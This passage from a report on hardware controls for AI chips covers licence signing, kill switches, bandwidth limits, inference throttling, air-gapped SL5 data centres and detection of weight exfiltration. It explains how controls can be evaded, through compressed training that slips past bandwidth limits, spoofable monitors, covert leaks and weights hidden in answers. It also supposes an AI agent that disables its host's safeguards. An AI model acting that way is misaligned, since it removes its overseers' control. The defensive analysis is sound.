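Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular model weights or approved kinds of work. Stolen weights would then not run even on a chip with a valid licence, unless the thief could pass them off as an approved model. This would protect against misuse much better than a simple off-switch, but it is much harder to do because the security blocks would have to recognise what the chip was computing. Petrie mentions it only as future work.

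### Who signs the licences

Licensed chips can be trusted only as far as the authority that signs their licences, because anyone with the signing key can keep any chip running and anyone who can stop the signatures can turn every chip off. In the firmware proposal, Petrie argues that chipmakers should probably not make licensing decisions, because they have commercial interests and might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. They could still use their existing servers to distribute licences approved by a regulator.

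Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, consider having a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licences. They want licences to form part of a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could use to halt the largest training runs. A licence that only counts clock cycles is a crude tool for this, because withholding it stops a chip from serving customers as well as from training. The authority would therefore have to know which chips were being used for training before it withheld their licences.

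The volume of signatures limits how carefully anyone can consider each one. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 every second. Monthly renewal would reduce this to about 3,900 per second. At either rate, officials could approve a list of owners, but a computer would have to do the signing. That computer must hold a usable key and answer requests at all hours, which makes the key harder to protect than one locked in a vault.

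Requiring several signers protects against the theft of a single key. Petrie gives the example of a rule that two-thirds of the approved regulators must sign each licence. If there are n signers and a licence needs k of their signatures, then

keys a thief must steal = k

refusals that stop all licences = n − k + 1

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
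| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so for a given number of signers, making licences harder to forge makes it easier for a few signers to shut everything down. Adding signers improves both figures, but each new signer must also protect a key and run a service that never stops.

An attacker who steals enough keys to sign licences can produce an unlimited number of them, and the off-switch no longer works. Petrie recommends storing keys in specialised secure hardware and giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one theft affects only some of them. Recovering from a theft is harder because, in the embedded design, the manufacturer wires the public key into the circuit, and nobody can replace it once the chip has left the factory. The regulator would have to choose between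 letting thieves run those chips and cutting off their honest owners too.

The firmware version avoids this problem because an update can replace its public key if the matching private key is stolen. But a chipmaker that can sign new firmware can also change whose licences the chip accepts, or remove the licence check altogether, and the list of licence signers doesn't reveal this power. Even if six governments shared control of the licences, a thief who stole Nvidia's firmware key, or a government that gave orders to Nvidia, could bypass the licences without the agreement of any of the six.

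Coercion is harder to detect than theft because the signatures are genuine. A government could order a signer on its territory to approve a favoured company or refuse a foreign one. Under a 2-of-3 rule, one coerced signer could not bring about either outcome, provided the other two were independent. Three regulators in closely allied countries would offer less protection than three independent signers.

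A war, a cyberattack or a damaged cable could cut off a signer. With a dead man's switch, the chips would then stop just as if the signer had refused a licence. Petrie proposes making licences last for days, to allow time to restore the connection, and arranging other routes such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. If every copy of the keys were destroyed, the chips would never run again, so the authority would need encrypted backups in several countries.

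Longer licences give honest owners more time in an emergency, but they also give smugglers more time. They don't help after a power cut, because in the embedded design every allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. A data centre with 10,000 chips would then need 100 million new signatures before it could work normally again.

A compromised chip could also use its licence requests to leak secrets from a high-security data centre, because an outsider cannot distinguish the random numbers in those requests from encrypted data. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers at each renewal. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send about 160 kilobytes, because each number takes 16 bytes. Model weights are far too large to leak quickly this way, but passwords and encryption keys are small.

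### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues against building such controls into chips. It says that a secure system has several layers of protection so that one failure cannot bring it down, whereas a kill switch creates a single control that can disable everything. It calls this "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company notes that its GPUs are used in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It also cites the Clipper chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws, and says the government's back door undermined users' confidence even before anyone abused it. Nvidia does not object to optional features under the user's control, such as remotely wiping a lost phone. It compares a hard-wired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

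Parts of this argument do not apply to an operating licence. CNAS had already argued that governing chips requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. The Clipper chip was meant to let the government read private messages, whereas a licence gives the authority no access to data. The owner knows about the licence before buying the chip, and the main version of Petrie's security block contains no secret to steal. It is therefore wrong to call the licence "spyware", or to call it a "backdoor" if the design is public and works as described.

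"Kill switch" is a fair description, however, and Nvidia's point about a single failure still holds. Petrie's design puts thousands of independent locks on the chip, but they all depend on licences from the same authority. A successful attack on that authority could stop a million chips, including some that hospitals rely on. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre chips. This would exempt the processor inside a scanner, but the cloud service that analyses the scanner's images would still depend on licensed chips.

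This objection is strongest against a rule that covers every AI chip in the world. CNAS would begin with exports to countries with a high risk of smuggling, where the objection is weaker because a failure would affect fewer people and the alternative might be a ban on selling the chips at all.

Nvidia has changed its position on tracking chips but not on disabling them. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, reports that the company's location software has no kill switch. A chip therefore still works if its owner stops reporting its location. Nvidia praised optional features of this kind in 2025, but it now requires foreign cloud companies to use the software, as Stanciuc reported.

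The company also disputes the need for stronger measures. In October 2026 it said that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products, and that the amount was tiny compared with China's own computing power. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the statement from MIT Technology Review. The company's claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that diverted chips make up about a third of China's total.

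American lawmakers have so far avoided the issue. The Chip Security Act rules out any requirement for a kill switch. Representative Bill Foster wants to go further. In 2025, Reuters reported that he planned a bill requiring rules to prevent chips from starting up outside their authorised locations. According to Bot Mutiny, he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Foster expects the recent smuggling scandals to put pressure on chip companies. No text of the bill has appeared, so it is unclear who would sign the licences.

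### China and other buyers

China's government has treated the possibility of an American off-switch as a reason to distrust American chips. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold in China. According to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said that American AI experts had revealed "location tracking" and the ability to "remotely shut down the technology". Taipei Times (2025) links the summons to American proposals for tracking exported chips and reports that Nvidia denied the accusation a week later. None of those proposals had become law, and an actual licensing requirement would cause more suspicion than they did.

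Audits and published designs may not matter much for export controls. The US government would sign licences so that it could stop a chip in China, and no audit will make a Chinese buyer comfortable with that. A published design could prove that the chip contains no other hidden controls, but the US government could still stop the chip, which is the buyer's main fear.

A treaty would require a different arrangement, because China would insist on a share of the keys. China, the United States and a neutral party could each hold one key under a 2-of-3 rule. Neither country could stop the other's chips or approve its own without a second keyholder, so the neutral party would decide every dispute between them. The United States would have to accept that China and the neutral party could together shut down data centres in Virginia. Either government seems unlikely to agree to this unless it fears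 uncontrolled AI more than a shutdown by the other two keyholders.

Buyers in other countries can look for another supplier. A government that runs its public services on licensed chips gives a foreign authority the power to stop those services within days, and it may accept slower chips to avoid that risk. If enough buyers switched, the United States would lose both sales and influence over how people use the chips. CNAS also worries about the "de-Americanization" of supply chains, but it argues that far-reaching export controls create that risk and could alienate partner nations. It says controls on the chip would make such broad export controls less necessary and allow narrower ones.

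Which effect is larger depends on what the buyer gets in return. Petrie suggests that licensed chips could go to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes stricter controls only for chips without such security features, which would make licensed chips easier to buy than the others. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department promise manufacturers access to export markets if they build the features, so that the research would need no public money.

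These offers become less attractive as other countries start to sell comparable chips, and Ansari expects the leverage over manufacturers to erode between about 2032 and 2036. A manufacturer that began the embedded design now might have it in widespread use only shortly before then.

### Abuse by governments

A government could use the same switch against people who have done nothing dangerous, by refusing licences to a newspaper, a company that supports the opposition, or an ally in a trade dispute. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information and control could obstruct legitimate business, restrict innovation and infringe personal freedoms. The information is also a danger in itself, because intelligence agencies and thieves would want it. Petrie would let the authority ask applicants who they are, where their chips are and what they intend to do with them, and the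 answers would form a register of a country's most important computing.

Supporters of licensing can reply that governments already have much of this power, since they can cut off electricity, seize servers and order cloud companies to close accounts. But those measures require officials to act against a particular person, often with a warrant, and they usually work only within the country's borders. With licensing, officials can disable chips, including those abroad, by not renewing the licence.

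The law could limit the licensing authority's power by allowing it to collect only chip identities and check them against a list of stolen and diverted chips. It could also require the authority to renew every licence unless it published a reason for refusing, and allow a court to review each refusal. Independent signers could prevent one government from acting alone, but they would offer little protection to a country without a key if the key holders acted together.

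A long licence may be the most practical protection, because it gives an owner time to appeal. A 90-day licence would let a newspaper go to court while its chips kept running, but it would also give a smuggler 90 days of use if the chips stayed powered on.

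## Limits on networking and speed

An operating licence governs everything a chip does, but designers have also proposed narrower controls that let the chip keep working. A networking limit is meant to prevent large training runs by slowing the exchange of data between chips. A throttle slows AI work on the chip itself.

### Why training needs fast links

Training a frontier model on one group of chips would take far too long, so developers put copies of the model on many groups and train each copy on different data. At each step, every group calculates a gradient, which is a small change to each weight. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same change, so that the copies stay identical. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so the groups may have to exchange hundreds of billions of numbers at every step.

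Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of data-centre links at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A home internet connection might upload at a thousandth of the speed between servers.

Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other. Each one takes in and produces text, which is very little data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that a group of 72 chips answering questions needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, while a group training a model with 671 billion weights needs roughly 100,000 times as much. They found a similar gap in a small test on two servers with two A100 chips each, where training sent 2–3 gigabytes per second between the servers and answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes. A limit set between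 these levels should block training without affecting inference.

### A fixed set of chips

The best-known version of this limit comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened export rules and invited designs for exempt chips. BIS's example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips that could communicate freely with each other. Traffic between the set and anything outside it could not exceed 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) in at least one direction. Each chip would use a secret key, held in a tamper-proof root of trust, to prove to the others that it belonged to the set. A buyer could train small and medium-sized models on such a product but not the largest. BIS raised the limit only as a question, and it never became a rule.

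Kulp and colleagues at RAND call this arrangement a "fixed set". It resembles what engineers call a pod, a collection of GPUs joined by the fastest links. Lockwood describes two common pods, an H100 server with eight GPUs and a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips with 72.

The effect on ordinary training would be severe. Suppose each set holds one copy of the 671-billion-weight model and sends its gradient at two bytes per weight:

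size of gradient = 671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.34 terabytes

time to send it once = 1.34 terabytes ÷ 1 GB/s = 1,342 seconds, or about 22 minutes

The usual averaging method sends roughly twice that volume over each link, so one exchange would take about 45 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10 seconds as a reasonable length for a whole training step without a limit. At 45 minutes a step, a run that would otherwise take 100 days would take about 74 years.

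### Training that communicates less

That calculation assumes that the groups exchange full gradients after every step. Researchers who want to train models over the internet have spent several years avoiding this. In DiLoCo, one such method, each group trains alone for tens or hundreds of steps before the groups average their accumulated changes.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues combined this with heavy compression in *Covenant-72B* (2026). Their groups exchanged changes once every 30 steps. Each group sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and saved the remainder to add to later rounds. This made each update more than 146 times smaller. The resulting model has 72 billion weights, and in March 2026 Lidin and colleagues described its training as the largest run of its kind. The model scored 67.1% on a standard test of general knowledge, compared with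 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text.

The table below compares this run with three others over the internet. The last column uses the common approximation that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text.

| Model | Year | Weights | Tokens of training text | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
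| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Internet training is still well behind the frontier. Even Covenant-72B used only about 5% of the 10^25 operations at which the EU's extra duties begin, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. But a smuggler with a few thousand data-centre chips in fixed sets would be much better placed than these volunteers. Covenant-72B's participants mostly had eight powerful chips each, while a fixed set could have 256, and 1 GB/s is faster than most internet connections.

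Applying Covenant-72B's method to the 671-billion-weight model shows how much of the limit's effect it removes. Each compressed update would be about 18 gigabytes. With 20 sets taking part, each would send one update and receive 19 every 30 steps, or every five minutes of computing. The table assumes the chips wait during each exchange.

| How the sets exchange changes | Limit on each set | Time per exchange | Length of a 100-day run |
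|---|---|---|---|
| In full, every step | 1 GB/s | 45 minutes | 74 years |
| Compressed, every 30 steps | 1 GB/s in both directions | 6 minutes | 7 months |
| Compressed, every 30 steps | 1 GB/s outgoing only | 18 seconds | 106 days |
| Compressed, every 30 steps | 1 megabyte per second in both directions | 4 days | 320 years |

The third row matters because BIS suggested limiting "at least one" direction of data transfer. With compressed updates, a set receives far more than it sends, so a limit on outgoing data alone would barely slow the run. These figures assume the method works as well on a model nine times larger, which nobody has shown publicly. Still, a limit that adds a few months to a training run is a weak reason to exempt a chip from export controls.

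Scher and Thiergart argue that developers would do large training runs in a few big data centres if the runs were legal, but that a state cheating on a treaty ban would probably spread its run over many smaller ones. Their example of a site that could contribute to such a run has 5,000 chips. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor small sites as well as large ones.

### Lower limits and smaller groups

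One answer, based on the last row of the table, is to set the limit much lower. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with only enough outside bandwidth for the text going in and out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose about 1 megabyte per second, a thousandth of BIS's figure. They tested this limit against DiLoCo by training a small model on their two servers, with one exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still produced bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second. Their monitor easily detected the bursts, which a limit of 1 gigabyte per second would have let through.

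A limit this low also interferes with legitimate work. In the same tests, generating images produced peaks of 700 kilobytes per second, close to the limit. Loading a model is a bigger problem, because at one byte per weight, moving the 671-billion-weight model onto a group of chips would take nearly eight days at 1 megabyte per second. Operators would need an exception for loading, perhaps through a server that checks which model is being loaded, and anyone trying to evade the limit would try to use the same exception.

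The other approach is to make the groups smaller. In DiLoCo, every group must hold a complete copy of the model and the extra numbers needed for training. Together these typically take about 16 bytes per weight, or about 11 terabytes for the 671-billion-weight model. That would fit in a fixed set of 256 H100s, which has about 20 terabytes of memory, but not in a much smaller set.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design in which each group of chips would have just enough memory to run the largest permitted model. It was published by Lucid Computing, a company that develops such controls. Training takes 6 to 10 times as much memory as inference, so a group would have perhaps a sixtieth of the memory needed to train a model ten times larger than the limit. Lucid Computing estimates that training that larger model would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as normal,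 but the estimate comes from an analysis the company generated with an AI model. Nobody has yet built or attacked the system.

A developer can also divide one copy of a model between groups. Pluralis-8B was trained this way over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. Each machine held only one part of the model, and Avraham and colleagues compressed the data passing between parts by a factor of about 100. The run was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster. Lucid Computing would counter this by sending every incoming message to a randomly chosen group, so that one part of the model cannot reliably reach the next. This depends on the operator being unable to choose which groups share a router. Otherwise, the penalty might fall to about 25 times.

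How the limit is enforced matters as much as where it is set. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor is software that runs on the owner's machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable" in that form. A device outside the servers would be harder to spoof, and they mention a prototype by Amodo that limits traffic with programmable network cards. No existing chip has the limit built in. As of April 2026, Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate supercomputing. The two designs published since then begin to fill that gap, but the amounts of traffic they would allow each group differ by a factor of more than 100.

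### Why networking limits do little against most misuse

A networking limit slows communication between groups of chips, but running a trained model requires little communication outside one group. A fixed set of 256 chips could run several copies of a frontier model at full speed. Even with its outside connection limited to 1 megabyte per second, the set could send out half a million tokens per second, at two bytes per token.

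The limit would therefore not affect a customer who asks a hosted model for harmful help (route 1), or a thief who runs stolen weights on a few dozen chips (route 2). Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model (route 3) takes so little training that it can be done inside one group. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its design does not address fine-tuning, or the training of models small enough to fit in a group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts at tasks, consists mostly of inference and might also escape the limit.

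Networking limits would therefore hinder only barred groups that obtain chips (route 4) and want to train a large model of their own. They would not affect an insider (route 5) who uses an existing model. A similar limit on data leaving a building could make model weights harder to steal, but it would restrict connections to the outside world rather than connections between chips.

### Slowing a chip while it runs

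Misuse mostly happens when a model runs, so a control on inference would be more relevant. In July 2026 Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University published the most detailed design so far for slowing inference inside a chip. They were mainly concerned with an AI agent that has broad access to its host computer and could disable any software safeguard, though they also considered malicious people. Their controls are circuits that no software can see or change.

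The Princeton team simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running the calculations that dominate three models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They restricted the chip's access to data without changing its arithmetic circuits. An A100 keeps most of its data in a large main memory. A smaller, faster store called the L2 cache serves the whole chip, and each core has a small shared memory of its own. The team tested ten ways of restricting these stores and the connections between them, cutting each resource in stages to one-eighth of normal or making delays up to eight times longer.

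The results depended on whether the model was reading a prompt or producing an answer. When a model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens together and reuses each piece of data. It can do other calculations while it waits for more data, so delays hardly matter, but it needs enough nearby memory to hold the data. When the model produces an answer, it generates one token at a time for each user and has to fetch its weights again for every token. The chip has too little calculation to do while it waits, so longer delays slow it badly.

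Ma and Forzani selected four controls. A flip-flop, in the fourth column, is a small circuit that stores one bit.

| Control at its strongest setting | Speed lost reading a prompt | Speed lost producing an answer | Flip-flops added | Cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| L2 delay eight times longer | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not measured in this way |
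| One-eighth of the L2 response rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| One-eighth of shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

They say each control would need under about 10,000 flip-flops, although two of the designs slightly exceed that. All four together would add about 26,000. At a couple of dozen transistors per flip-flop, that is well under a million transistors on a chip with 54 billion. Petrie's off-switches would need 400 million. The estimate leaves out the circuits that would receive and check the order to slow down.

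The controls also act quickly. At the A100's speed of 1.41 billion cycles per second, 5,000 cycles last about 4 microseconds and 80,000 last about 57 microseconds. The study gives the longer time as about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error. Shrinking the L2 cache takes longest because the chip stops adding data to the closed part but can still use the data already there until newer data replaces it.

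No single control slows prompt reading and answer generation equally, so a real system would combine several. If two controls each halved the speed and their effects were independent, together they would leave 25% of the original speed. Most pairs left more than independence would predict, because both controls restricted the same bottleneck, but a few left less. The right combination also depends on batch size, the number of requests the chip handles together. With larger batches, generating answers becomes more like reading prompts, and the delay that worked so well with small batches loses much of its effect.

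### Graded slowing compared with a shutdown

A full off-switch suits a threat that is certain and severe, but operators are seldom that certain. The classifier example earlier in the report produced about five false alarms for every correct one. If each alarm shut down a job for an hour while someone investigated, about five honest users would lose an hour's work for every correct alarm. If the chip ran at half speed instead, each would lose half an hour. The operator could slow a job slightly on weak evidence and more as the evidence grew.

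Ma and Forzani also tried their controls on six programs unrelated to language models, in areas such as scientific computing and graphics. These lost much less speed than the AI calculations, except for one physics simulation that relied heavily on shared memory. By contrast, switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

A throttled agent might switch to a smaller model to regain speed. Ma and Forzani count this as a success because the smaller model should be less capable. That is reasonable for an agent that is dangerous because of its intelligence, but a smaller model may be good enough to write fraudulent emails.

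The study deliberately leaves open how anyone would detect the misuse. The chip itself could classify what a model is doing, but this would require much better methods for interpreting models. Alternatively, a trusted authority outside the chip could send a signed order. Whoever held that authority's key would face the same problems as a signer of operating licences. The order might also never reach a stolen chip. To work against someone who controls the building, the chip would therefore have to run slowly unless it had a valid licence.

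A hosting company faces fewer of these difficulties because it controls the building and can send the order itself. But it can already use software to slow a customer's computing or close the account, so a hardware throttle would help mainly if that software failed, for example because an agent had taken over the host computer.

All the performance results come from simulations of one chip. The team estimated the speed of whole models by adding up the simulated times of their main calculations, and did not test training or groups of chips working together. They expect the same approach to work on newer chips, which depend even more on memory, but nobody has built the controls into a physical chip or tried to defeat them on one.

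Even a perfect throttle would do little about misuse that needs only a few answers. At the strongest settings tested, the throttle leaves chips running at a fifth of normal speed, whereas RAND's offline licensing would leave them at 1%. Someone who needed speed, for instance to attack thousands of computers before their owners could install a fix, would have to find five times as many chips. But generating 50 answers of 1,000 tokens each takes about 17 minutes at 50 tokens per second, and would take less than an hour and a half at a fifth of that speed.

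## Air-gapped data centres

Limits on traffic between groups of chips do not stop a thief from copying a finished model out of the building. To prevent that, designers limit traffic between the data centre and the outside world. The strictest limit is an air gap, which means the data centre has no outside network connection. Governments have long air-gapped classified computers, but doing the same with AI is harder because a model is only useful if questions can reach it and answers can leave, and its developers constantly change the software around it.

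### From a filtered connection to none

An ordinary AI data centre has many links to the outside. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a data centre into four zones. Models run in the computing zone, the storage zone holds data, and administrators configure the machines from the management zone. The access zone connects the other three to outside networks and checks who is logging in. The storage zone may also exchange data with outside systems, for example when a model looks up a company's documents before it answers.

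The least strict form of isolation is a filtered connection, in which a firewall lets approved traffic through and blocks the rest. Software updates, users' questions and the model's answers all cross the same link. This is cheap and convenient, but an attacker whose traffic looks ordinary will get through, and someone might break into the firewall, which is itself a computer.

A hardware cap on outgoing data limits how many bits can leave per second, whatever they contain, so no one has to judge the content. Stolen data can still get out, but only slowly.

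A data diode lets data pass in one direction only. In a typical optical version, one side has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver, so no signal can return. A diode that points inwards can deliver software and data to a secret system without letting anything out, as in Cankaya's inspection facility. One that points outwards can send out results and security logs, but nobody can use it to send commands in. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send extra copies or error-correcting data.

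Answering questions requires traffic in both directions. An operator can use one data diode for questions and another for answers, but together they form a two-way connection that an attacker could try to use like any other. Security then depends on the machines between the two diodes, which control what passes from one to the other.

An air-gapped data centre has no connection to outside networks, so people carry software and data in on a drive and bring results out the same way. This removes a remote attacker's direct route, but someone could still carry a model out, since a trillion weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. An air gap therefore needs guards, locked rooms and rules about who may carry what in and out.

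### The SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the fullest attempt to turn the top level into requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, although according to the draft this does not imply endorsement. The standard is designed for an attacker comparable to a team of 1,000 experts with years to spend, a budget of up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. Its goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of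 deciding to do so, and it therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

It describes two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, where a company develops, trains and internally uses its models. This network has no connection to outside networks and no part that the public can reach. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected weights and the systems that need direct access to them.

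The draft uses "air-gapped" more loosely than usual. The SL5 Network can cover several sites, including offices in a city, joined by encrypted cables. Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one alone would not expose it. The enclaves also exchange code and answers with the network around them. An attacker would have no direct path to the weights from the public internet, but would have one after breaking into the SL5 Network.

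Suppose a researcher wants to train a protected model further on data from outside. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and a person reviews what the software flags.
2. The researcher writes the training code outside the enclave, because the draft bans interactive coding inside. The company tests the code and signs it.
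3. The enclave's chips prove their identity and firmware by attestation. They check the signature on the code and refuse to run anything unsigned.
4. Training takes place inside the enclave, and the chips encrypt the data they send each other.
5. The enclave cuts the results down to what the researcher needs and sends them out through a link with a hardware cap.

Two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest of five clearance levels. Experiments written by an AI model run outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges.

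Thiergart and colleagues concede that several of these steps are weak. In step 1, the best screening software cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's data, and they say that fixing this will take research breakthroughs. In step 3, an attacker might leak data by combining several signed programs that are each harmless alone. Current commercial chips are also inadequate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the processor beside them for protection, the same dependence that weakens confidential computing.

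The rules for the building come largely from American standards for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following an authorised person in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Shielding blocks the radio signals that all electronics give off, and power equipment prevents outsiders from gaining information from changes in the electricity supply. Only people with the highest clearance may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

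A private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. It also lets the company's own chief security officer certify the building. Self-certification is weak for a standard meant to defeat intelligence agencies, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether it gives meaningful assurance.

### How long a theft would take

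Section 3.9 of the draft contains the control most directly relevant to theft. It requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that copying the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft leaves companies to set the limit according to the size of the model and the attacker they expect, and an appendix lists the threshold as an open question.

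The basic calculation is simple:

time to copy a model = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bits per second

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. Sending it out of the data centre at 1 megabit per second would take about 93 days. A thief who first compressed the weights to one bit each would need only about 12 days. The compressed copy would perform worse than the original, but it might still be worth stealing.

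The table below gives the same calculation for other caps. Its last column shows how much useful work each cap allows at two bytes per token.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy at 8 bits per weight | Time to copy at 1 bit per weight | Tokens of answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kilobits per second | 51 years | 6 years | About 300 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | 62,500 |
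| 8 megabits (1 megabyte) per second | 12 days | 35 hours | 500,000 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 62.5 million |

The third row is the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for traffic between groups of chips. It would make large training runs very slow, but a thief could still take a compressed copy of a trillion-weight model in a day and a half, so a limit meant to stop theft has to be much lower.

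If a company wanted even the one-bit copy to take a year, it would have to cap the link at about 32 kilobits per second. That would leave room for about 2,000 tokens per second, enough for 40 people to receive answers at 50 tokens per second each. The company could serve more people by not sending out the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. If nine-tenths of the tokens were reasoning, the same link could serve ten times as many people.

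A public service would need a far higher cap. Cankaya's example of a large fleet answers about 17 billion requests a day. At 1,000 tokens each, the answers alone would need about 3 gigabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the full terabyte in 42 minutes. The draft acknowledges that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. That is plausible for a company's internal research but false for a popular chatbot.

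A bandwidth cap also protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 1 megabit per second, a one-megabyte file describing a new training method could be copied out in eight seconds. A cap also cannot stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's legitimate answers, a danger the draft also notes.

Each enclave has to fit in one building, so the cap also complicates training across several sites. For the 671-billion-weight model discussed earlier, a full set of weight changes is 1.34 terabytes, which would take about 124 days to send at 1 megabit per second. Even the heavily compressed version, at 18 gigabytes, would take 40 hours. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry the changes between sites once a day on encrypted drives, and ask for better ideas.

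### Checking answers for hidden weights

An attacker who controls the computers that run a model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Simple filters that look for strange text are easy to evade. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed a stronger check that relies on how a model chooses its words.

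At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software uses random numbers to pick one. Those numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so a second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token. Someone who hides data in an answer has to change some of these choices, which the second computer can detect.

1. The inference server answers a request, using a known seed.
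2. The prompt and the answer go to a verification server with separate hardware and software, so that an attacker who controls the first machine does not also control the second.
3. The verification server runs the model over the whole answer at once. This is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the answer one token at a time.
4. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce it.
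5. It flags answers that differ too much from what the model should have produced.

Step 4 needs an estimate because honest servers do not always produce the same output. The rounding differences that complicate checks on training runs can also change which token a model outputs. An attacker can hide a little data among these innocent differences, so the method limits the leak but does not stop it.

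Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. For the largest, it reduced the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible. In their example of a data centre that sends out about a terabyte a day, the check would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

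The method might combine well with a cap. If the same 200-fold reduction applied to all the traffic on a 1-megabit link, copying the trillion-weight model would take about 51 years instead of 93 days, and copying its one-bit version would take more than six years instead of 12 days. These figures assume that only checked answers cross the link and that results from a 30-billion-weight model hold for one over 30 times larger, which nobody has shown.

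The rate of false alarms is uncertain. The paper's abstract puts it below 10^-2, or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10^-2%, or 0.01%. For every million items checked, that could mean nearly 10,000 false alarms, which a security team would probably start to ignore, or only 100, which it could investigate.

Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who copies a model in minutes will finish before anyone can react. If the theft takes weeks, security staff have time to find it, and if it takes years, the model may be obsolete before the thief has all of it. The researchers aim to move a data centre from level 3 to level 4 and to lay a basis for level 5. The method does not cover leaks by other paths, or a model that gives away its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

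### A data centre that only answers questions

Much of the difficulty in the SL5 draft comes from research, which constantly needs new code and data. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) avoids this difficulty by describing a secure inference data centre, a building that only runs finished models. RAND designs it for the same top level of security.

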